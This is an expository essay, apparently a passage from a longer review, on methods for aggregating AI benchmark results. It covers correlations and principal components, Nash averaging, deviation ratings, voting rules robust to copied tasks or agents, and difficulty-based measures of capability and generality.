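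Shi and colleagues also looked for benchmarks that provide independent information. They started with the one that correlated least with the others, and kept adding the one that was least similar to those already chosen. Once they had chosen 12, each remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them. This suggests that much of the collection is redundant, but the choice of these 12 is less convincing. They include the two smallest benchmarks, which have five and eight tasks, and the one with five was chosen first. Results on five tasks depend heavily on chance, so they would correlate weakly with any other benchmark.

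A table of correlations among 54 benchmarks has no inverse when the results come from only 16 systems, because some weighted sum of the benchmarks is the same for every system. To get an inverse, a designer would need more than 54 systems or would have to stabilize the calculation with an extra constant, as the spectral weights do.

Pooling varied benchmarks makes AI rankings more reliable for the reason Spearman gave. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the difference between models would persist with new tasks, new harnesses and new benchmarks. The projected reliability of a ranking across different kinds of task, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.44 when all tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks were spread over nine. Adding infinitely many similar tasks to a single benchmark would raise the ranking's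 reliability by at most about 0.10.

In their formula, the error from a model's special strengths on particular benchmarks shrinks in proportion to the number of benchmarks, but this holds only if the benchmarks are really different. Cutting one benchmark into nine and counting each piece separately would raise the projected reliability, but a model that was unusually good at the original benchmark would be unusually good at all nine pieces, so this error would not shrink.

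### The population of agents

One objection to all these methods is that correlations depend on the population of agents as well as on the tests. Suppose general ability contributes 3 units to the variance on each test and the parts specific to each test contribute 7, so that tests correlate at 0.3. If we add some very weak and very strong agents, the contribution of general ability might rise to 7 units. The correlation is then 0.5, and the first component's share for three tests rises from 53% to 67%, even though the tests haven't changed.

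The Harbor results come from a population of this kind. It includes small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano as well as some of the strongest models at the time, which probably makes the first component larger than it would be among similar models. The harnesses also affect the results. When Shi and colleagues analysed only the eight systems that ran in the same harness, the first component accounted for 73.7% of the variance between benchmarks. Adding the eight systems in harnesses made by the models' own developers reduced this to 67.1%. The next component, with 10.1%, separated the two groups of systems completely, so it reflected a difference in software rather than a second ability.

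Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern when it analysed benchmark results in late 2025. One component reflected general capability. The next mainly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively strong at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. This second component might not have appeared if no company had trained models in this way.

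It is less clear whether correlations change with the level of ability. According to Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the general factor explains less of the variation in scores among abler groups of people. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo looked for this pattern in two populations of programs: entries in a 2015 competition for programs that play many video games, and simple programs in artificial environments. He found it in neither, and the results did not clearly support the opposite pattern. Current language models are very different from these programs, so the question remains open for them.

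An agent's score can depend on which other agents took the test. If a company enters ten slightly different versions of one model, the correlations between tasks change, which changes the weights and everyone's scores. A designer can prevent this by calculating the weights once, from a fixed reference population, and applying them to every later agent. Publishers of human intelligence tests already use a reference sample of people to define an average score, but a test that compares very different agents has no natural reference population, just as it has no natural reference learner.

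### Demand scales

One can score abilities without correlations by rating what each task requires. Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They described the levels on 18 demand scales, including attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A level of 0 means a question makes no demand of that kind, and the highest level is 5 or more. A language model used these descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. An agent's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

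These ratings don't depend on which agents took the test or on how the benchmarks divide the questions. Splitting professional law into contracts and torts leaves every question with the same 18 ratings. Copied questions also distort the scores less than they would distort an average over questions. Doubling the law questions adds results at levels that the test already covers, but doesn't add a scale. The extra results can still shift an ability score somewhat, since an agent that is unusually good at law will succeed more often at those levels.

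The method depends on accurate ratings and on the choice of scales. Zhou and colleagues chose the scales from existing theories of human and machine abilities, and five of the 18 concern knowledge of different fields. If someone averaged the 18 abilities with equal weights, knowledge would account for 28% of the score. Merging the five knowledge scales into one would leave 14 scales and reduce that share to 7%. Zhou and colleagues report a separate ability for each scale, so the problem arises only when someone combines them into a single number.

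## Weights from the results of the tested agents

Even when abilities are measured separately, someone must decide how much each one counts in a total. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed calculating the weights from the agents' results. Principal components do this too, but they give a copied task extra weight. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted weights that adjust to copies, so that designers could include every available task without first deciding which were redundant. Their method, *Nash averaging*, comes from game theory.

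### A game between agents and tasks

Nash averaging treats the table of results as a game between two imaginary players. The agent player picks an agent and the task player picks a task, and neither knows the other's choice. The agent player wins the agent's score on that task, and the task player loses the same amount. The agent player therefore wants the score to be high, and the task player wants it to be low.

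Agent A scores 0.9 in board games and 0.3 in language, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.6. If the task player always picked language, the agent player would pick B. The task player would then gain by switching to board games, and the agent player would respond by switching to A. No fixed pair of choices is stable, but the players can instead choose at random. Their probabilities form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing only their own.

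Here the task player has to pick board games with a probability w that makes A and B equally good choices:

0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w)

The solution is w = 0.375, which gives both agents an average of 0.525. The agent player picks A a quarter of the time and B the rest, which makes the two tasks equally hard. Nash averaging uses the task player's probabilities as weights, so language gets 62.5%. The agents tie because this is the weight at which the lead in a weighted average passes from A to B.

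Suppose the designer now splits language into reading and writing, and each agent scores the same on both parts as on the whole. The task player can divide the 62.5% between the two parts in any way, so there are many equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the greatest *entropy*, −(sum of p × log p), which is larger the more evenly the probabilities are spread. Tasks with identical results therefore get equal weights.

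| Task | Weight before the split | Weight after the split | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Language, or reading | 62.5% | 31.25% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Writing | – | 31.25% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nash average | | | 0.525 | 0.525 |

### Copied agents

The same method works when agents compete directly, as in chess. Each player picks an agent, and the payoff is the log-odds of that agent winning (the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of about 99%, or log-odds of 4.6. In equilibrium, each agent has a weight of 1/3 and a Nash average of 0.

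If someone adds a copy of C, the weights become 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and every agent's Nash average is still 0. Although A and B play as before, B's plain average rises to 1.15 because it now beats two opponents, and A's falls to −1.15 because it now loses to two.

### What the proof covers

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that copying leaves the equilibria essentially the same. A copy has the same results as the original, so moving weight between them changes nobody's payoff. Each equilibrium of the original game therefore remains an equilibrium however the original's weight is divided between the two. Conversely, adding the two weights turns any equilibrium of the larger game into one of the original game.

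They conclude that copies make no difference to the scores, but this doesn't follow when the original game has several equilibria. The proof covers the whole set of equilibria, while the entropy rule picks one of them and may pick a different one after copying. Consider three agents and two tasks:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Nash average | Nash average after copying task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
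| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.30 |

The agent player always picks X, so the task player has no reason to prefer either task, and the entropy rule gives each of them half of the weight. After task 2 is copied, each of the three tasks gets a third, so task 2 and its copy together have two thirds and Y overtakes Z. Copies can't change the best score, because the value of such a game is the same in every equilibrium. An agent that the agent player picks with positive probability in at least one equilibrium always keeps that score, as X does here. Other agents' scores can change, even if they had tied for first. For example, if Y had scored 0.6 and 0.4, it would have tied with X at 0.50 before the copying and then dropped to about 0.47.

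Near-copies raise a different problem. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if every payoff between agents changes by at most ε, an equilibrium mix that was unbeatable on average can lose by at most ε. However, the weights can jump. Their example starts with another cycle, where the first agent tends to beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first, each with log-odds of 1 (a probability of about 73%). They then add a growing advantage for agents earlier in the list, so that the first agent's log-odds against the third are −1 + 2ε.

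| Size of the advantage | First agent's weight | Second agent's weight | Third agent's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| ε = 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 |
| ε = 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slightly above 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once ε passes 1/2, the first agent beats both others and gets all the weight. The second agent's Nash average then drops from 0 to about −1.5, although the results have hardly changed. A small measurement error near such a point could therefore change the scores greatly. Local voting among nearby tasks avoids this problem.

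### Humans and Atari games

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. Most of the agents were learning programs, but they also included human players and a program that pressed buttons at random. Points mean different things in different games, so the researchers scaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1.

Humans tied for first place with four programs, at 0.354. The plain average for humans was 0.47, and seven other entries had higher averages, up to 0.755. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans, and that the collection had too many games of the kind programs were good at.

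The result depended on only five games, because the other 49 had no weight. Double Dunk had 32%, Centipede 29%, Private Eye 22%, Asterix 13% and Montezuma's Revenge about 5%. The tie between humans and the four programs shows that no program was better than humans at all five games. It doesn't show that they were equally good overall, because all agents that the agent player picks with positive probability must have the same score.

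The conclusion about humans is now out of date. In 2020 Agent57, a DeepMind program, beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual collection. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 agents, including Agent57 and other newer programs, and humans came 18th on the plain average.

### How the tested agents affect the weights

The equilibrium depends on which agents are tested. Suppose we add a third agent, D, to A and B, and it scores 0.8 in board games and 0.5 in language. The weight of board games drops from 37.5% to 20%. B and D tie at 0.56, while A falls from 0.525 to 0.42. Adding D puts B well ahead of A, although the two were tied before and their scores in each domain haven't changed.

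An agent's improvement can also raise its rival's score. If A's score in board games rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and D is absent, the task player picks board games less often. The weight of board games falls to 1/3, and the overall scores of A and B both rise to 0.533. A score that rises because another agent has improved is hard to interpret as a measure of an agent's own intelligence.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found the same sensitivity in real results. For eight programs and 54 Atari games, Nash averaging gave all the weight to four games: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. When they added human and random play, the weight moved to Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Montezuma's Revenge, so only Breakout was in both sets. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to an earlier program, tied for first with three others both before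 and after the change, but humans replaced one of the three.

Some weights are zero because the task player avoids tasks that the leading agents find easy. In AgentBench, a test of language models as agents, GPT-4 came first in seven of eight tasks. Lanctot and colleagues found that Nash averaging gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the one task where GPT-4 didn't come first, and the rest to household tasks. GPT-4 then tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. These weights are reasonable for measuring how an agent does when an opponent chooses the tasks, but few users of a language model face such an opponent.

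If one task were impossible, so that A and B both scored 0 in it, the task player would always pick it, and both would have a Nash average of 0. Scaling each task so that the best agent gets 1 prevents this, but the scale then depends on which agents were tested. Lanctot and colleagues point out that without any scaling, all the weight in the Atari data would go to Skiing, where the raw scores are below −10,000. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) avoids the problem by using agents' ranks instead of their scores. With this method, Rainbow is the strongest agent on the Atari data even when an opponent chooses the games.

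Results also can't distinguish two tasks if every tested agent does equally well on both. For example, if every agent reads exactly as well as it writes, Nash averaging treats reading and writing as copies. Testing an agent that can read but can't write would separate them. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using a varied set of agents. They also note that the method takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

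### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues changed the game so that the task player looks for tasks on which the models' scores differ, rather than the hardest tasks. Two players each pick a model, and a third picks a task. The first player wins the difference between the two models' scores on that task, and the second loses the same amount. The task player wins the size of the difference, whichever model is ahead. A task that every model fails earns the task player nothing, so impossible tasks no longer dominate the results.

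Games with three players can have many Nash equilibria with different payoffs, and finding even one can be hard. Marris and colleagues therefore use a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. A lottery draws a choice for every player at once, and no player can gain on average by deciding beforehand to make one fixed choice instead. For A and B, the method leads to this lottery:

| Chance | First player's model | Second player's model | Task |
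|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | B | Board games |
| 20% | B | A | Board games |
| 60% | B | B | Language |

A player who follows the lottery averages 0. If the first player always picks A instead, the payoff is 0.5 in the first row, 0 in the second and −0.3 in the third, for an average of −0.08. Always picking B gives an average of −0.10. These two numbers are the *deviation ratings* of A and B, so A ranks slightly higher.

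Many lotteries meet the condition. To choose among them, the method minimizes the largest gain from any fixed choice, including a choice of task. It then fixes the gains that can't be lowered further and repeats the process with the rest until every choice has a rating. This can be done efficiently by solving a series of linear optimization problems.

Copying a model or task doesn't change the ratings. The copy always has the same gain as the original, and the lottery can divide probability between them without affecting any other gain. The possible combinations of gains are the same as before, so the method, which chooses by gains, arrives at the same ones. Choosing by gains also solves the problem with X, Y and Z. In the two-player game, Y and Z have equal deviation ratings, about 0.19 below X's, with or without the copy of task 2.

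The scale of the scores still matters. A is ahead of B because it leads by 0.5 in board games and trails by only 0.3 in language. If the designer doubled all the language scores, A would trail by 0.6 in language and B would be ahead. The ratings also depend on which agents are present, since the task player can only use differences between those agents.

Marris and colleagues tried the method on August 2024 results from LiveBench, an 18-task test of language models. Four models tied for first: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each had its own strengths. For example, Claude was good at generating code and Gemini at summarizing. Marris and colleagues argue that one shouldn't rank such models without further assumptions about what matters. That is sensible, although someone who has to choose one model will need those assumptions.

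On the newer Atari results, Agent57 and two other programs tied for first under the three-player ratings. Humans rose from 18th to seventh because they did relatively well in games where many programs did poorly.

### Copied prompts in tests of language models

Open rating systems are especially vulnerable to copies of questions because anyone can submit them. In Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, compare the answers of two language models and choose the better one. The models get Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses, as in chess. Someone could raise a model's rating by submitting many versions of a prompt that it handles well.

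*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) also uses a game with two model players and a prompt player whose goal is to separate the models. One model player, the king, can choose any model. The other, the rebel, receives a penalty for choosing the same model as the king. This discourages them from settling on the same model, which would leave the prompt player with nothing to compare.

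The game has many equilibria with different ratings, and ordinary entropy is a poor way to choose among them. Maximizing it gives each of two options half of the weight, but if the second option appears three times, its copies together get three quarters. Liu and colleagues instead use *affinity entropy*, which accounts for how similar the options' payoffs are. It is largest when each group of identical options has the same total weight, however many copies the group contains. The mix that maximizes it serves as a starting point for finding a Nash equilibrium, or as a target for choosing a coarse correlated equilibrium.

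Liu and colleagues tested this with 17 models and 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, which were chosen to separate strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers and also came first among the models. They then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo ranking had dropped significantly, but its equilibrium ranking stayed the same even after 500. When they used ordinary entropy instead, the rankings changed. Adding slightly altered copies changed the equilibrium rankings only gradually, even with 1,000 of them.

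This is good evidence that the method resists copied prompts. It is much weaker evidence that Gemini was the best model, because Gemini judged its own answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured them.

They also simulated what happens when developers build each new model to get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models specialized in whichever skill was most common among the prompts. Under the equilibrium ratings, developers moved from one skill to another, and the models improved more broadly. The simulation assumed a few unrelated skills, so real development may differ.

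### Copied candidates and copied voters

The idea of ignoring copies appeared earlier in voting theory. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer one party's candidate to a rival. If the party runs a second, nearly identical candidate, the 55 votes may split into 28 and 27, and the rival wins with 45. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a criterion, *independence of clones*, that rules this out. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them, and adding a clone must not change whether one of the clones wins.

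Lanctot and colleagues apply voting rules to AI by treating agents as candidates and tasks as voters. Each task ranks the agents by their scores, so the tasks don't need a common scale. All nine voting rules they tried ranked Rainbow first among eight programs on the Atari results. A rule that meets Tideman's criterion also prevents a developer from changing the winner by entering several versions of one model. This guarantee applies to complete votes, but *active evaluation* collects results gradually. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of this process, ranking errors generally increased after eight near-copies joined the original eight agents.

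One such rule, the *maximal lottery*, is a direct forerunner of Nash averaging. Two players each pick a candidate, and the payoff is the number of voters who prefer the first player's candidate minus the number who prefer the second's. The equilibrium probabilities determine the winner, by a random draw if necessary. Nash averaging allows payoffs of any size and can include tasks in the game, so it can also handle copied tasks.

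Tideman's criterion doesn't cover copied tasks, which correspond to additional voters. In the example with A and B, board games count as a vote for A and language as a vote for B, so they tie. After the designer splits language into reading and writing, both count as votes for B, which wins by two votes to one. In a real election this would be right, since a second voter with the same opinions is another person whose vote should count. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that voting theory offers only half the protection an open test needs. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues also treat benchmarks as voters when they choose a small set to represent a larger one. If 23 of 100 benchmarks rank a model first and each chosen benchmark represents ten, at least two of the chosen benchmarks must rank it first, even if the 23 are copies of one another.

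Lanctot and colleagues defend counting copies, because a method that ignores them gives a designer no way to make an important task count for more. They prefer to let the designer set the weights directly. The designer could then restore the tie between A and B by giving reading and writing half a vote each, but would first have to notice that the two tasks were copies.

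## Replacing domains with levels of difficulty

Sorting tasks by difficulty might make domains unnecessary. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) aims to measure how general an agent is without relying on other agents' results or on "a predefined partition of subdomains". It defines an agent as fully general if the agent solves every task up to some difficulty, even a low one.

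Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, illustrate the idea with calculators. A pocket calculator is general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for it, because those problems are harder. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be very general, because it would fail on some of the easiest problems.

### Two agents with the same average

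Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two agents, here called U and V, on six tasks of four questions each. Both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly.

| Agent | Scores on the six tasks | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.5 on three, 0.75 on three | 0.625 | 0.016 |
| V | 1 on three, 0.75 on one, 0 on two | 0.625 | 0.203 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. U looks more general because its scores vary less and because V fails two tasks completely.

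However, the variance depends on how the designer groups the questions. If every question counts as its own task, both agents have a variance of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also regroup the questions into four domains, and U now looks like the specialist because it failed every question in one of them.

If we sort the questions by difficulty, V does consistently well on the easy ones but its scores drop sharply on harder ones, while U is about equally unreliable at every level. By the new definition, V is more general.

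### Capability and generality

An *agent characteristic curve* shows an agent's average success ψ(h), from 0 to 1, at each difficulty h. *Capability* is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 10. To measure generality, one also needs to know how far along the scale the successes lie:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

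*Spread* and *generality* are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and generality = 1/S

If an agent solves everything up to difficulty c and nothing beyond it, Ψ = c and M = c²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If some of its successes move from easy tasks to hard ones while Ψ stays the same, M rises and generality falls.

Suppose that two of the six tasks are easy, two are medium and two are hard, and that each level covers one unit of difficulty.

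| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.875 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| V | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 1.875 | 0.33 | 3.02 |

For V, M is 1 × 0.5 + 0.875 × 1.5 = 1.8125, where 0.5 and 1.5 are the midpoints of the first two levels. The spread is then √(3.625 − 3.516), or about 0.33.

Generality makes sense only alongside capability. An agent that solves all the easy tasks and nothing else has infinite generality and a capability of only 1. If V learned to solve half the hard tasks, its capability would rise to 2.375 but its generality would fall to 1.44.

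The curve also doesn't show why an agent fails. An agent that made random mistakes on three eighths of the questions at each level would have the same curve as U, which neglects a whole domain.

### People, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare tests with different difficulty scales using a normalized generality that runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 for an agent that solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing harder, and 0 for one whose success doesn't depend on difficulty. Some of their results are below.

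| Test | Subjects | Measure of difficulty | Mean normalized generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze, such as size | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Search cost | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognizing objects | People, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | Number of smells | 0.28 | 0.16 |
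| Classifying irises | 419 programs | Neighbours of another species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises | 419 programs | Depth of a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |

In the maze test, about 13% of people had a normalized generality below 0, meaning they tended to fail on the easier mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. The measure can therefore identify general individuals even in a group with no dominant general factor.

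The letter series show specialization more clearly. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions had capabilities between 11 and 12, but they were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series based on such progressions but missed easier ones based on other patterns.

The rats' generality was low because their success depended only weakly on how many smells they had to remember. This casts doubt on the usual way of scoring their test, which is to count how many correct choices a rat makes before its first mistake. That method assumes a rat's memory works perfectly until it is full.

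Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also looked for a version of Spearman's law of diminishing returns, in which more capable agents would be less general. They found a notable negative correlation between capability and generality in only one of the two analyses of irises. The very high positive correlation for recognizing objects may be partly due to the test's narrow range of difficulties.

Normalized generality depends on that range. If a designer added a fourth level that nobody could solve, U's normalized generality would rise above 0, but its ordinary generality would stay at 0.69. The two measures can also rank real groups of agents differently. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) analysed two computer chess championships, using each opponent's final score as the difficulty of playing it. Average generality rose from 0.52 in 2005 to 0.87 in 2015, but in the later paper the normalized average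 for the same championships fell from 0.73 to 0.41.

### Copies within a level

The curve doesn't remove the problem of copies, because success at a given difficulty is still an average over the tasks of that difficulty. Suppose board games and language are both of medium difficulty, and agents A and B from the earlier example solve every easy task and no hard ones. The designer then splits language into reading and writing, and each agent scores the same on both.

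| Agent | Medium success before | Capability before | Generality before | Medium success after | Capability after | Generality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.60 | 2.041 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.000 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.000 | 0.53 | 1.53 | 2.004 |

B overtakes A on both measures, just as it did under equal weighting. Within a level, the method is an equal-weight average.

However, adding copies of tasks at one level doesn't reduce the weight of the other levels. Suppose the designer of the test with U and V adds eight copies of an easy task. Easy tasks would make up 10 of the 14 tasks instead of 2 of 6. V's plain average would rise from 0.625 to 0.84, but its capability would stay at 1.875 because the easy level still covers one unit of difficulty. With ten equally wide levels, copies at one level can change capability by at most a tenth of its maximum. But a designer who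 copies language tasks at every level can still shift the whole curve.

When difficulty is a precise number, few tasks have exactly the same difficulty, and one can draw the curve by joining the points with straight lines. Each task's weight is then half the distance between its two neighbours on the scale. If tasks lie at 4, 5, 6 and 7, the one at 5 has a weight of 1. Adding a near-copy at 5.1 gives the pair a total weight of 1.05, an increase of only 0.05. Unfortunately, an unrelated task at 5.1 would share the weight in the same way, because the weights depend only on the tasks' difficulty and not on whether they require similar skills.

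Hernández-Orallo noticed this gap, warning in *I.G* that even when tasks are sorted by difficulty, all the solutions at one level may be of the same kind. He proposes giving equal weight to every solution of a given difficulty, then dividing each solution's weight among the tasks it solves. If one program solves both reading and writing, and another of the same length solves board games, language counts once and A leads again.

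This remedy moves the counting problem from tasks to programs. A skill with many equivalent programs of a given length gets more weight than a skill with only one. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, had considered the same remedy but found it more natural to use a measure over the tasks within each level, weighting them by the simplicity of their descriptions.

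The problem also arose in practice when Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 49 video games with five variants each. They plotted the results both with the variants as 245 separate items and with each game's variants merged, and the difficulty scale didn't determine which was right.

METR's time horizon is another score based on difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper still uses the square-root rule described earlier to reduce the weight of tasks in large families, because ordering tasks by human time doesn't stop a large family from dominating the score.

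Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks in 79 families. They checked their estimates with equal weight for tasks, with equal weight for families, and with the square-root rule. Their new methods predicted success better than the standard one under all three, so that finding didn't depend on how they weighted families. Testing several weightings is sensible, but it doesn't show which one to use when the results disagree.

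### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that AI evaluation should be based on generality rather than intelligence. They note that models that score higher on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test often taken as a measure of intelligence, don't always rank higher on LMArena, where people compare models' answers. In their view, evaluators can measure how widely a model succeeds without assuming a fixed list of important tasks or a hidden trait that explains the results.

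Their best argument is that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The average can't distinguish them or predict how they would do on a test with more hard tasks, which is a good reason to report the whole curve.

Dhar and colleagues also claim that weighting by difficulty and taking spread into account makes the results "invariant to task relabelling". This is true if relabelling only changes the tasks' names, because they average over a fixed probability distribution of tasks at each difficulty. But any score with fixed task weights has this property, and the difficulty scale doesn't supply the distribution. If an evaluator adds copies of some tasks and counts every task equally, the distribution and the curve both change. Their claim that averaging over n tasks reduces the estimation error by a factor of about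 √n doesn't help with copies, because it assumes the tasks are independent.

Their formula for spread has a further problem. They present it as following the 2021 paper, but it is different:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. On a scale from 0 to 3, this newer formula gives a spread of about 0.29 to both an agent that solves only the easiest third of the scale and one that solves only the hardest third. The 2021 formula gives 0 to the first and 2 to the second. The newer formula also gives a spread of 9.1 to an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 10, so that agent would count as far less general than one that stops at difficulty 1. The case for reporting the curve doesn't depend on the newer formula, but the 2021 formula is the better choice for anyone who wants a number for generality.

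### The choice of difficulty function

Once difficulty is defined, a designer can measure capability without a list of domains, and in some cases without any further weights. In his 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo considers defining difficulty as the length of the shortest acceptable policy, ignoring running time. If an agent with an 80-bit program does acceptably on a task, the task's difficulty is at most 80, because the agent's program is itself an acceptable policy. The area under the agent's curve is therefore finite if only acceptable results count as successes, even if the difficulty scale has no upper limit. Legg and Hutter's sum, by contrast, needs shrinking weights to stay finite.

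Changing the reference machine also affects the results less. With simplicity weights, an extra bit of description halves a task's weight, but here it only moves the task one unit along the difficulty scale. If every difficulty rises by 5 and an agent solves all the tasks below the old starting point, its capability rises by 5 and its generality stays the same. However, a machine that makes some tasks harder and others easier can still change their order.

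The width of each level now matters the way the weight of a domain did. When the three levels are equally wide, U and V both have a capability of 1.875. If the designer makes the hard level twice as wide, U's capability rises to 2.5 and V's stays the same. If the easy level is twice as wide instead, U's capability is 2.5 and V's is 2.875. Neither change alters the order of the tasks. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that rescaling difficulty, for example with a logarithm, changes the area.

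Difficulty therefore has to be measured on a numerical scale, not just labelled. If easy, medium and hard each count as one unit, splitting medium into two levels raises its share of the total from a third to a half. On a numerical scale, the two parts would together be as wide as the original level. Even then, averaging over each part separately can change the weights of its tasks if one part contains more tasks than the other.

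The time a task takes people gives a numerical scale, but equal steps on it need not be equally hard for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

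The two analyses of irises show that changing the difficulty function can change which programs score highest, even when the flowers and the programs' answers stay the same. The first analysis bases a flower's difficulty on how many of the ten most similar flowers belong to another species. The most capable program was then a neural network, and the most general was a type of decision tree. The second uses the number of steps that a decision tree needs to classify the flower. With this measure, the most capable program was a linear discriminant, which separates species with straight boundaries, and the most general was a support vector machine.

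A difficulty function can also hide a neglected domain. If all the hard tasks in a test were translations, an agent that couldn't translate would seem to have limited capability rather than a narrow range. At the extreme, a designer could rate multiplying odd numbers as harder than multiplying even ones, and a calculator that handles only even numbers would then be perfectly general. Defining difficulty as the amount of computation needed to find a solution by search would help, because the ordinary method of multiplication works for both odd and even numbers.
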